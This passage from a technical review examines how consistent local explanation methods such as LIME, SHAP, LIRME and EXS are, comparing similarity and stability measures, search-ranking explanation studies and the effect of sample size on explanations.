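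Averaging can also hide disagreement. An average similarity of 0.9 may mean that all pairs differ a little, or that one pair in ten has nothing in common. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* therefore also reports the percentage of pairs whose distance exceeds a threshold, which distinguishes the two cases.

For heatmaps, where every pixel has a weight, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of image quality. Its usual form compares small windows at the same position in two pictures:

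$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The $\mu$'s are the average brightness of the windows, the $\sigma^2$'s their variances and $\sigma_{ab}$ their covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows. It can be negative and is at most 1. SSIM compares groups of neighbouring pixels, so it responds to shapes, which a pixel-by-pixel ranking cannot do. But two blank windows score 1, so a large empty background can raise the average even if the bright spots are in different places. Moving a thin bright line by a few pixels lowers the score sharply, though a person would probably read both heatmaps the same way.

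### What length does to a score

Suppose one explanation of the five-word document reports words 1 and 2, and another reports words 1, 2 and 3. The two lists agree as far as the shorter one goes, but their Jaccard index is 2/3. Dividing the overlap by the length of the shorter list would give 1. Extrapolated RBO would also give 1, because it assumes that the missing part of the shorter list would have agreed with the longer list as well as the visible part does. The choice of measure therefore determines whether shortening a list counts as inconsistency. That choice is limited because, according to Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2020), most measures of the stability of feature selection apply only to sets of features, and others only to complete rankings.

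Lists of equal length can also overlap by chance, especially when they are long. If two explanations each pick $k$ of $d$ features at random, each feature on the first list has a probability of $k/d$ of being on the second, so the lists share $k^2/d$ features on average. When $k=d$, both lists contain every feature, so *MCIR* leaves out the Jaccard index of the top 20 for a data set with 20 features.

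Longer explanations would have a higher Jaccard index even if they contained no information, because longer lists of features overlap more by chance. In one experiment, Amparore and colleagues explained models that predict drug consumption from ten features. They concluded that LIME was highly stable only for linear and logistic models and for longer explanations. With ten features, lists picked at random would have an average Jaccard index of 0.27 if they contained four features and 0.67 if they contained eight.

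Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, subtracts the overlap that chance would produce and divides by the most that was left to gain:

$$I=\frac{r-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d}=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Identical lists score 1 and random lists average 0 at every length. The five-word document shows how much this can matter:

| Lists | Shared, $r$ | Expected by chance | Overlap, $r/k$ | Corrected score |
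|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {1, 3} | 1 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} | 3 | 3.2 | 3/4 | −1/4 |

The longer lists look more alike but get the lower score. Any two lists of four words chosen from the same five must share at least three, so their lowest possible score is −1/4.

The lowest possible corrected score depends on the length of the lists, so negative scores at different lengths are hard to compare. It reaches −1 only when each list contains half the features and the two have none in common. The score is undefined at $k=d$, where the formula divides zero by zero, and it still ignores order and weights. The correction matters most for tables with few columns. It makes little difference for long texts, because two random lists of ten words from a text of 200 share only half a word on average.

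Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, turned such considerations into five requirements for any measure that compares sets of features:

1. It is defined for lists of any length, including lengths that vary from run to run.
2. It falls when the selection of features varies more.
3. Its upper and lower limits do not depend on how many features there are or how many a list contains.
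4. It reaches its maximum when all lists are identical, and only then.
5. Random lists get the same score on average, whatever their length.

None of the 15 measures they found in the literature met all five. The Jaccard index fails the last, and Kuncheva's index fails the first because it needs lists of equal length. Their own measure meets all of them:

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\big(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\big)}$$

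$s_j^2$ is the sample variance, across runs, of a variable that is 1 if the run selected feature $j$ and 0 if it did not. $\bar k$ is the average length of the lists. The denominator is the variance expected from random selection. When all lists have the same length, $\hat\Phi$ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. The measure also works for lists of different lengths, but the difference lowers the score. For the lists {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, only word 3 varies, and the score is $1-0.1/0.25=0.6$.

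Nogueira and colleagues developed the measure for feature selection on changing training data, but it can be calculated from the lists alone. They also derived confidence intervals for it. Few studies of explanations report these, even though every consistency score comes from a limited number of runs. To interpret the scores, they use a scale from studies of agreement between human raters, where by convention a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. They also warn that having many measures to choose from can lead researchers to pick the one that makes their own method look most stable.

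### Two indices for LIME

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, measure the stability of features and weights separately. They run LIME several times on the same input with the same settings, so both indices measure repeatability. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average overlap $r/k$ over all pairs of runs, as a percentage. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses a 95% confidence interval for each weight, which is the weight plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For each feature, they compute the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, counting only runs that selected the feature. The CSI is the average of these shares over all features, as a percentage.

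Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a model that used 20 features to predict whether loan applicants in Italy would repay. Each explanation reported seven of the features. For one applicant, both indices were high across ten runs with a suitable kernel width and $\lambda$, and low when the two settings were badly chosen. VSI isn't corrected for chance, so random lists of seven features out of 20 would score 35 on average.

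A less obvious weakness of CSI is that it can stay near 100 even when the weights are too imprecise to use. Two intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the weights differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. If both runs estimate the same quantity and the standard errors are right, that happens in about 0.6% of pairs at any sample size, because drawing fewer samples makes the weights vary more but also widens the intervals. A low CSI suggests that either the standard errors are too small or the runs are estimating different quantities, for instance because LIME selected different features to fit alongside the one being compared.

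### How far down a ranking is reliable

Most of these measures reduce a pair of explanations to one number and do not show which part of the explanation varies. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask instead how many of the top features have a trustworthy order. They explain one input many times with fixed settings, so that each feature has a distribution of weights rather than a single weight, and rank the features by their average. Then they measure how far apart two distributions $p$ and $q$ are:

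$$\delta(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int\max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

The distance between two distributions is a Jaccard distance for curves, which is one minus the ratio of the area the curves share to the total area they cover. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which the distributions of any two of the top $k$ features are at least $l$ apart. Conti and colleagues set $l$ to 0.9.

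If both weights are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages that differ by $\Delta$, the distance is $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$, where $z=\Delta/2\sigma$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A distance of 0.9 requires averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In the five-word document, the weights of words 1 and 2 differ by 0.10 and those of words 2 and 3 by 0.02. If $\sigma$ is 0.02, these gaps are 5 standard deviations and 1 standard deviation, so only the first is wide enough and $k$ is 2.

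That result relies on a lenient definition, which compares the top two words with each other but not with word 3. If the errors of words 2 and 3 were independent, word 3 would overtake word 2 in about a quarter of the runs, changing the list of the top two words. Conti and colleagues also describe a group version that avoids this problem by comparing every feature in the group with every feature outside it. When they applied it to LIME on data about customers who cancel a service, the top six features formed a separate group in about 60% of explanations, and the top four in only about 30%.

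The main experiment used four data sets, on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customer cancellations ("churn"). For each, Conti and colleagues explained 50 inputs 50 times with LIME, SHAP, DiCE and a random baseline. DiCE looks for altered inputs that would change the prediction, and one can derive weights from those alterations. LIME and SHAP used the same background data and the same sample size. Conti and colleagues report how often each method's $k$ was at least as high as another's, from which one can work out how often it was strictly higher. These are the results for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees:

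| Data set | SHAP above LIME | LIME above SHAP | LIME above DiCE | DiCE above LIME | DiCE above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 70% | 4% | 66% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 26% | 68% | 12% | 36% |
| Mobile phones | 84% | 4% | 82% | 0% | 18% |

The remaining cases are ties. DiCE never scored below the random baseline, but on the churn data it tied with the baseline for 96% of the inputs. SHAP also did better than LIME for the three other kinds of model tested.

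SHAP's perfect record on the churn and diabetes data sets is due more to its sample size than to the quality of its explanations. With so many samples, its weights were practically identical in every run, and two weights that never vary count as fully separate however close they are. Conti and colleagues accept that enough sampling would remove the variation they want to measure, and present the comparison as a demonstration rather than a judgment of the methods. The distance between two features can also approach 1 when they have the same average weight but one varies far more between runs, even though neither is more important than the other.

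## The first test of the criterion, on search rankings

Verma and Ganguly (2019), in *LIRME*, proposed explanation consistency as a way to judge explanations of search results. A search engine scores each document against the user's query and sorts the documents by score. Many engines do this in two stages. A simple word-matching formula such as BM25 picks a few candidates out of millions of documents, and a neural network then rescores them. In *Unified Framework for Pointwise Explainable Information Retrieval*, Agarwal (2024) follows the query "what is the daily life of thai people" through both stages. BM25 ranked a short passage about *sanuk*, the Thai idea of fun, fifth, and the network moved it to first. A local explanation of the new ranking would list the words in the passage that most affected the network's score.

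### How LIRME and EXS explain a score

LIRME, short for Locally Interpretable Ranking Model Explanation, applies LIME to the score that a ranker gives one document, while the query stays fixed. Agarwal describes three ways of making the altered copies, which he collected from LIRME and a similar method, EXS:

1. The random sampler deletes a random number of words from random positions.
2. The masking sampler cuts the document into chunks of a fixed size and keeps each chunk with a fixed probability.
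3. The term-frequency sampler picks some of the document's distinct words from the search index and repeats each one as often as it occurs in the original.

The three samplers create different copies, so their explanations may differ even with unlimited samples. The random sampler can delete one "sanuk" and leave the other two, whereas the term-frequency sampler keeps all three or none. Masking removes neighbouring words together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. The term-frequency sampler also takes its words from an index that stores them as stems, such as "languag", so a network trained on sentences scores a bag of stems instead.

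Accounts of LIRME differ on the surrogate. According to Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022), in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, it is a LASSO model, which minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi_i\big(S_i-g(z_i)\big)^2+\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

Here $S_i$ is the ranker's score for copy $i$, $g(z_i)$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\pi_i$ is the copy's weight, as in LIME. The last term penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many of them to exactly zero. Agarwal says that LIRME uses ridge regression by default. Ridge regression, which LIME also uses, penalizes the squared coefficients and rarely sets any to zero.

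The difference affects what a test of explanation length can show. If LIRME fits a ridge model to all the words, a longer explanation only lists more of them, so comparing the words on both lists would show perfect agreement even if the explanation were poor. If $\alpha$ determines how many words are kept, each length needs a new fit, and agreement between lengths is informative.

EXS, which Singh and Anand introduced in *EXS* (2018), fits a linear support vector machine, which was designed to separate two classes. It therefore has to turn a copy's score $S'$ into a probability that the copy is relevant. Singh and Anand offer three ways to do this. The binary version gives a copy a 1 if it outscores the document at some chosen rank $c$, and a 0 otherwise. The rank version gives $1-r/c$ to a copy that would come in at rank $r$, and 0 to any copy that falls below rank $c$. The score version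 compares the copy with the top-ranked document, whose score is $S_1$:

$$1-\frac{S_1-S'}{S_1}$$

This simplifies to $S'/S_1$, which is the ranker's score rescaled. Apart from a cap at 1, the score version of EXS therefore has the same target as LIRME. The other two versions explain what keeps the document among the top $c$, so their explanations can change with $c$. If a passage scores so highly that every altered copy stays in the top ten, the binary version labels them all 1, which leaves no variation to explain.

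### The two measures and their results

Verma and Ganguly tested LIRME on TREC-8, a benchmark in which human assessors had marked the documents relevant to each query. They judged the explanations by consistency and correctness.

Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage describe the first measure as robustness to changes in the method's hyper-parameters, such as explanation length and sample size. Agarwal defines it the same way and adds the formula, Kendall's tau between the ranked lists of words. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, describe it as stability "across perturbations", which sounds more like repeatability. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage report that LIRME's explanations were consistent across both lengths and sample sizes. They find the definition plausible but note that Verma and Ganguly supported it with intuition rather than argument.

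The correctness measure compares the explanation with a standard answer. To build this answer, Verma and Ganguly took all the documents that the assessors had marked as relevant to a query. They scored each word with LM-JM, a classical formula that favours words that are more frequent in a document than in the whole collection, and averaged each word's scores over the relevant documents containing it. Correctness is the similarity, for instance the cosine, between the resulting list of weights and the explanation.

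Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage report that LIRME's correctness by this measure never exceeded 30%, whatever the explanation length or sample size. This suggests that the explanations were stable but mostly wrong, though the low score may be due to the standard answer as much as to the explanations.

Agarwal's example makes it possible to see why. He built the standard answer for the Thai query from ten relevant passages and got a cosine of 0.25 for LIRME's explanation of the *sanuk* passage. The ten heaviest terms in the standard answer were:

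| Term | Weight | Term | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| thai | 0.73 | à | 0.14 |
| songkran | 0.35 | siames | 0.13 |
| thailand | 0.34 | april | 0.13 |
| chiang | 0.21 | festiv | 0.12 |
| languag | 0.17 | isan | 0.11 |

Of these ten terms, only "thai" occurs in the passage. An explanation can list only words from the passage, so if these ten terms were the whole standard answer, the highest possible score would be 0.76, for an explanation that named only "Thai". An explanation that gave equal weight to "Thai" and two other words would score 0.44, and one that gave equal weight to "Thai" and nine others would score 0.24. The measure therefore penalises long explanations even if the ranker used every word they list.

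The standard answer is also the same for every ranker. Suppose a faulty ranker puts an irrelevant page about Thai restaurants first because the page contains the word "life" many times. A correct explanation would put "life" at the top, but it would get a low score because "life" is not typical of the relevant documents.

### Whether rankers count words

Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage call this definition of correctness "unjustifiable". They argue that there is no objective way to establish whether a ranker has learned to use raw word counts, or how much weight it gives them. Developers seldom train rankers on raw counts, and traditionally use processed quantities such as BM25 scores instead. Saha and colleagues consider the overly simple standard answer to be perhaps LIRME's biggest flaw. Agarwal adds that Verma and Ganguly give no reason for choosing LM-JM.

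A later paper by Sen, Ganguly, Verma and a colleague, *The Curious Case of IR Explainability* (2020), provides a partial reply. They used 50 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages. For the top 100 results of each query, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a matching word's score from three quantities: its frequency in the document, the document's length, and the number of documents in the collection that contain the word. For DRMM, a neural ranker, they added the similarity in meaning between words. The average coefficient for word frequency was positive for all four rankers (BM25, two language-model formulas and DRMM), which means that they score a document higher when it repeats a matching word.

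This shows that at least one neural ranker, DRMM, responds to word counts, but it does little to support the correctness measure. Sen and colleagues studied how often a word occurs in the document being scored, whereas the standard answer for the *sanuk* passage consists mostly of words from other passages. The influence of word frequency also varied, even in formulas that include it explicitly. For one sample query, frequency helped to explain why BM25 ranked a document twentieth rather than first, but not why it ranked another document tenth.

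### Reading the answer off a decision tree

Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage proposed testing explanations on models whose workings can be inspected. In a decision tree, a document's decision path is the series of tests applied to it, such as whether the BM25 score of its title exceeds some value. A feature that appears in none of these tests played no part in the prediction.

They derived two standard answers from the path. The "impurity" version credits each feature with the change in the tree's running estimate after the test on that feature. In their example, the estimate starts at 0.375 and rises to 0.606 after a test on the document's web address, so the address gets a weight of 0.231. A test on the title then lowers the estimate to 0.532, so the title gets −0.074. The "frequency" version gives each feature its share of the tests on the path. The example path tests four features once each,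 so each gets 0.25. For a model made of several trees, both versions average over the trees.

Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage acknowledge that the impurity version favours features that the tree tests late, and that the frequency version ignores how much a test changed the estimate. Another difficulty is that LIRME and EXS change several features at once, so an altered copy can leave the original document's path and reach tests that were not applied to the original. Even a converged explanation may therefore give some weight to features off that path.

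The experiment used MQ2008, a benchmark that describes each document with 49 numbers. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage explained the scores of 1,963 test documents for 156 queries, using 2,000 samples per explanation. Because the features are numbers rather than words, they had to adapt both LIRME and EXS. Their version of LIRME divides each feature's values into four ranges, as LIME does for tabular data, and their version of EXS replaces features with their averages. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well either method explains a ranker that takes text as input.

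They explained two models, a single tree with up to four tests per path and a LambdaMART model made of three deeper trees. The LambdaMART model was a very poor ranker, with a score of 0.066 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. To compare explanations with the standard answers they used Spearman's correlation, a similarity based on Euclidean distance, and AUC. The last of these marks the top $K$ features as important and measures how well the weights separate them from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. By default $K$ was 5. The averages for LambdaMART were:

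| Similarity | Standard answer | LIRME | EXS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | impurity | 0.567 | 0.576 |
| AUC | frequency | 0.582 | 0.595 |
| Spearman | impurity | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Spearman | frequency | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Euclidean | impurity | 0.819 | 0.743 |
| Euclidean | frequency | 0.750 | 0.730 |

In Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage's results for this model, EXS has a slightly higher AUC than LIRME, although they write that LIRME was more accurate on every measure. Except in the Euclidean rows, the gaps are tiny compared with the variation between documents (a standard deviation of 0.09 for AUC and about 0.15 for Spearman). For the single tree, EXS was slightly ahead throughout, with an AUC of 0.697 and a Spearman correlation of 0.303 against the impurity version.

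Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage regard correlations of this size as negligible, which is probably too harsh for the single tree. A path with four tests leaves at least 45 of the 49 features tied at a weight of zero. If an explanation gives every feature a different weight, its Spearman correlation with the tree's weights stays just under 0.5, even if it ranks the four features the tree used at the top and in the right order. Against that maximum, 0.303 is a moderate result.

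Ties also help to explain why the average AUC for the single tree fell steadily as $K$ grew. Both methods did well at $K=1$ against the impurity version, so they often found the most important feature. But once $K$ exceeds four, some of the features marked as important are ones the tree never used. An explanation that ranked the four features the tree used first and the others at random would average an AUC of 0.9 at $K=5$ and 0.7 at $K=10$. The decline for LambdaMART was less clear. In both cases $K$ is a setting of the measure, not of the explanation, so the experiment tests correctness at one fixed sample size and does not test consistency.

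Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage were puzzled that documents with longer decision paths had more accurate explanations, but only by Euclidean similarity and only against the frequency version. The reason may be partly arithmetic. If a path tests one feature, the standard answer contains a single weight of 1, but if it tests four, the answer contains four weights of 0.25, and its overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) drops from 1 to 0.5. An explanation made up of small weights is closer to the second answer whether or not those weights are on the right features.

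### Occlusion in ir_explain

The decision-path method cannot test explanations of neural rankers, which have no decision paths. Agarwal's alternative works for any ranker. He developed it for the open-source library of methods for explaining search results that *ir_explain* (2024) introduced. To measure a word's importance, he masks every occurrence, runs the ranker again and divides the change in score by the number of occurrences. This is called occlusion, and it needs no relevance judgments.

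For the *sanuk* passage, the methods disagreed about the word that the passage is about:

| Method | Top three terms | Role of "sanuk" |
|---|---|---|
| LIRME | sanuk, life, thai | strongest support |
| EXS | life, thai, fun | counts against |
| Occlusion | thai, everyday, life | counts against |
| Words typical of relevant passages | thai, songkran, thailand | not in the top ten |

The network splits "sanuk" into the fragments "san" and "uk", and Agarwal suspects that it does not recognise the word at all, although a human reader would probably prefer LIRME's explanation, which ranks "sanuk" first. He leaves open why LIRME ranked it first. The masking sampler used in this run may be the reason. In the passage, "sanuk" is right next to "life" and "Thai people", so deleting a chunk often removes it together with words that do affect the network's score, and the surrogate may have attributed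 some of their effect to "sanuk".

In EXS's list, the fourth most important term was "contents" and the eighth was the passage's identification number, though neither appears in the passage's text. Both presumably come from the database record that stores the passage, which would mean that the network scored the record's labels along with the passage.

Agarwal then compared EXS with occlusion on ten queries and five documents for each. He took the ten words that EXS ranked highest, ranked the same words by occlusion and computed Kendall's tau. The average tau was 0.16, so the two methods put about 58% of the word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The results varied widely even within a query. For one query, tau was 0.69 for one document and −0.16 for another.

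Agarwal describes this as low consistency, but it is a disagreement between two methods and does not show which is wrong. Occlusion changes one word at a time, so it misses the combined effects of words. In the five-word document, it would give word 4 the same weight as word 1, whereas LIME with an infinitely wide kernel gives word 4 no weight. Two synonyms cause the opposite problem. If either one is enough for a high score, masking them one at a time changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

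Because tau ignores the sizes of the weights, Agarwal adds a second measure. It sums the absolute differences between the weights of the $m'$ words that two explanations share, and divides by the shared fraction of all $N$ words on either list:

$$\frac{N}{m'}\sum_{j=1}^{m'}|w_j-w'_j|$$

For two documents with the same tau of 0.07, the measure gave dissimilarities of 0.30 and 0.51, and the plots of the weights did look more alike for the first document. But the measure has a serious gap. If two lists of ten words share only one word, and that word has the same weight in both, the sum is zero and so is the dissimilarity.

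### Later studies of ranking explanations

Saha and colleagues report that in their experiments LIRME and EXS are often unstable, and that minor changes to a document can alter the explanation substantially. This is a failure of input robustness, so it does not contradict the finding that LIRME is consistent across settings. In an example with EXS, Agarwal changed "represent" to "represents" and "several" to "multiple" in the *sanuk* passage, and added the word "most". These edits changed "Thai" from the second strongest word in favour of the passage to a word against it.

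The example is weaker than it looks, because Agarwal's run on the original passage used only 100 samples to estimate weights for more than 30 distinct words. With so few samples, a second run on the unchanged passage might also have produced a different list. Running EXS several times on each version would separate the effect of the edits from that of random sampling.

Fernando, Singh and Anand studied a question-changing setting in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP* (2019). DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values using the internals of a neural network. It needs a reference document to represent the absence of content, much like the baseline in Integrated Gradients. They built references in several ways, such as averaging the numerical codes of all the words in the vocabulary, or of words sampled from documents outside the top 1,000 results. According to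 Saha and colleagues, no single reference gave the best explanations for all three rankers they tested. A user who switches rankers may therefore need a different reference.

More recent methods explain a whole list of results rather than one document's score, and their evaluations focus less on the choice of settings. Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2023) extended LIME to ranked lists and proposed new measures for judging the explanations. Two later methods, RankSHAP and RankingSHAP, explain ranked lists with Shapley values. In their survey, Saha and colleagues report that RankSHAP does better on fidelity, the extent to which the top features can reproduce the original ranking, but that its developers give no significance tests. "Consistency" has also acquired another meaning in this field. Pandian and colleagues (2024), whose work the survey describes, use it for the agreement between the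 document ranking computed from the full texts and the one computed from the extracts that serve as explanations.

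## How the number of perturbed samples changes an explanation

Verma and Ganguly found that LIRME's word lists were consistent across sample sizes, but Zhou and colleagues found that LIME's top five features kept changing across repeated runs with 1,000 samples. Both results can be right, because the effect of sample size varies from one prediction to the next. It depends on how badly a linear formula fits the model's scores and how close together the weights of competing features are.

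### Where the error comes from

The model adds no noise of its own, since it always gives the same score to the same copy. As Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME*, every sample therefore lies exactly on the surface the model describes. The error arises because LIME fits a linear formula to nonlinear scores. The residual $r_i$ is the part of sample $i$'s score that the converged surrogate cannot reproduce. In a small sample, LIME can wrongly attribute residuals to the effects of words.

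The converged surrogate of the five-word document is $0.40z_1+0.30z_2+0.28z_3$, so the residual is the pair term, $0.20\,s_4s_5$. It is +0.20 for half of the 32 patterns and −0.20 for the other half. Across all the patterns the residuals cancel, because those that keep word 2 have an average residual of zero and so do those that lack it. In a random sample they cancel only roughly. If the copies that keep word 2 happen to include more of the +0.20 cases, the fit credits the surplus to word 2. With coin-flip deletion and equal weights, the error in the weight of word $j$ is approximately

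$$\hat\beta_j-\beta_j\approx\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_{ij}\,r_i$$

where $s_{ij}$ is +1 if copy $i$ keeps word $j$ and −1 if it does not. Each term of the sum is zero on average, and its square is $r_i^2$. LIME draws the copies independently, so the variance of the sum is $m\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared residual. Multiplying by $(2/m)^2$ gives a variance of $4\sigma^2/m$ for the weight, and therefore a standard error of

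$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta_j)=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.20 and the standard error is $0.40/\sqrt m$ for every word, including words 4 and 5, whose converged weights are zero. The standard error is 0.04 with 100 samples and 0.013 with 1,000. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many runs of the model, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

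Whether two words come out in the right order depends on the error in the difference between their weights. Here the errors of words 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $0.16/m+0.16/m=0.32/m$. The converged gap between the two words is 0.02, and the error is roughly normally distributed, which gives the following chances of a wrong order:

| Samples | Standard error of the difference | Words 2 and 3 reversed | Words 1 and 2 reversed |
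|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 36% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.025 | 21% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 13% | below 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.6% | below 0.01% |

With 1,000 samples, word 1 is almost certain to rank above word 2, but word 3 ranks above word 2 in one run out of eight. The same number of samples can therefore be enough to rank some words in a list reliably but not others.

Turning the calculation around gives the sample size for a chosen risk of a wrong order. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the converged weights and the errors are uncorrelated,

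$$m=\frac{8\sigma^2z^2}{\Delta^2}$$

with $z=1.64$ for a 5% risk and 2.33 for 1%. Words 2 and 3 need about 2,200 samples for the former and 4,300 for the latter. A gap half as wide would need four times as many, and so would residuals twice as large. For words 4 and 5, which have equal weights, no sample size settles the order, though in that case neither order is wrong.

If a model is exactly linear, all its residuals are zero. A joint fit of all the words then has no sampling error, as long as the copies differ enough to separate the words' effects. Six suitable copies are enough to fit five words and a constant.

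This holds only if the fit includes every feature from the start, which it often does not. Zhou and colleagues generated 1,000 points from an exactly linear formula with three independent features, whose coefficients were 1, 0.75 and 0.70. They then used LASSO to add the features one at a time, as LIME does in their experiments. In roughly 20% of runs, LASSO added the weakest feature before the middle one. LASSO picks the next feature by its correlation with what the surrogate has not yet explained. When it chooses between the two weaker features, much of the strongest feature's effect is still unexplained and acts as noise.

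The same thing happens with the five-word document if we remove the pair term, which makes the model linear. Suppose LIME ranked words 2 and 3 by comparing the average score of the copies with and without each word, instead of fitting all the words together. The difference between the two words' estimated effects would again have a variance of about $0.32/m$, now almost entirely because of word 1. So a linear model can get an unstable list, even though a joint fit would recover its weights exactly.

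### Narrow kernels waste samples

So far all samples have counted equally. With a kernel of finite width, distant copies contribute little information. By a common rule of thumb, samples with weights $\pi_i$ are as informative as $(\sum\pi_i)^2/\sum\pi_i^2$ equally weighted samples. For the five-word document, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 750 equally weighted ones at a kernel width of 0.25 and about 250 at 0.10.

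Very narrow kernels cause a further problem, because the samples' weights shrink while the penalty $\lambda$ in LIME's fit stays at 1. A picture with half of its patches painted over gets a weight of about 0.5 at width 0.25, but 0.014 at width 0.10 and less than one ten-millionth at 0.05. A thousand such copies would weigh about 14 in total at width 0.10 and almost nothing at 0.05, where the penalty would push all the coefficients close to zero. Visani and colleagues demonstrate this distortion on a toy example and recommend dropping the penalty, since it is usually meant for noisy data.

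*GLIME* reports that LIME was more stable with the weighting switched off than with it on, especially at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. It proposes building the weighting into the random draws, so that copies near the input come up more often and none are wasted. One version, GLIME-Binomial, gave stable results with only 200 to 400 samples. It converges to the same explanation as LIME, so the added stability is a real reduction in error.

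A mathematical guarantee for LIME exists as well, but the numbers in it are of no practical use. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for a text with $d$ distinct words and a model whose scores never exceed $M$ in size, LIME's weights come within $\epsilon$ of the converged ones with probability $1-\eta$ if the sample size is at least of the order of

$$\max\Big\{M^2d^9e^{10/\nu^2},\;M d^5e^{5/\nu^2}\Big\}\,\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

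The $1/\epsilon^2$ factor is the square-root law again. But at the default width $\nu=0.25$, the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$ alone is more than $10^{69}$, so the bound is too large to help anyone choose between 1,000 and 5,000 samples. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that it becomes poor for long texts and narrow kernels.

### What happens in practice

For their demonstration, Zhou and colleagues used measurements of 569 breast tumours, with 30 features each, and a random forest of 500 trees that was about 95% accurate. Even the three features that were in the top five in all 100 runs varied in rank between runs.

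In a smaller test with 20 repetitions, they computed the average Jaccard index for the top feature, the top two and so on. S-LIME, their method for choosing the sample size, is in the last column:

| Features compared | LIME, 1,000 samples | S-LIME, up to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

LIME's index rises from 0.61 in the first row to 1.0 in the second, which means that the same two features always held the first two places and sometimes swapped. A value of 0.61 means that one came first in 15 runs and the other in 5. We would expect this from the five-word document example when two weights are close. The 0.85 for S-LIME is also less reassuring than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues saw only two different explanations, which differed in the fifth feature. A value of 0.85 therefore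 means that about 14 runs gave one list and 6 gave the other.

Zhou and colleagues also tested LIME on an artificial function in which two pairs of features have similar local weights. LIME's index was 1.0 except for the top two features, where it fell to 0.82, and the top four, where it fell to 0.79. At those lengths, the list has to separate the members of a pair. Differentiating the function at the test point gives slopes of about 10.9 for $x_1$ and 11.3 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should come before $x_1$, not after it as they expected. This mistake does not affect their result, because the index measures only whether the runs agree.

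Instability grew with the number of features. For a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, LIME selected from 600 features. Across 50 patients, the index for the top feature averaged 0.54, compared with 0.90 for the tumour data. With so many candidates, it is likely that some have nearly equal weights and that LIME selects an irrelevant one by chance.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, changed the sample size itself, which makes their test a direct measurement of explanation consistency. They used three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and three collections of text. For each document, they ran LIME with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples and compared the results with an explanation from the default 5,000. The similarities were:

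| Collection | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| S2D | 84.0% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 71.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% |

Explanations changed more for longer documents. Adding samples helped less as the sample size grew. For the film reviews, small changes in sample size still made a large difference below 4,000 samples.

The 5,000-sample explanation, with which the others are compared, is itself a random result. By the square-root law, the typical difference between a run with $m$ samples and this comparison run is proportional to $\sqrt{1/m+1/5{,}000}$. At 1,000 samples this is 1.7 times the difference between two runs of 5,000. At 7,000 it is still 0.93 times that difference, and with unlimited samples it would be 0.71 times. The curve therefore has to level off below perfect agreement even if LIME converges. A second run at 5,000 would have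 shown how much of the 18% average shortfall for GB would have appeared without changing the sample size.

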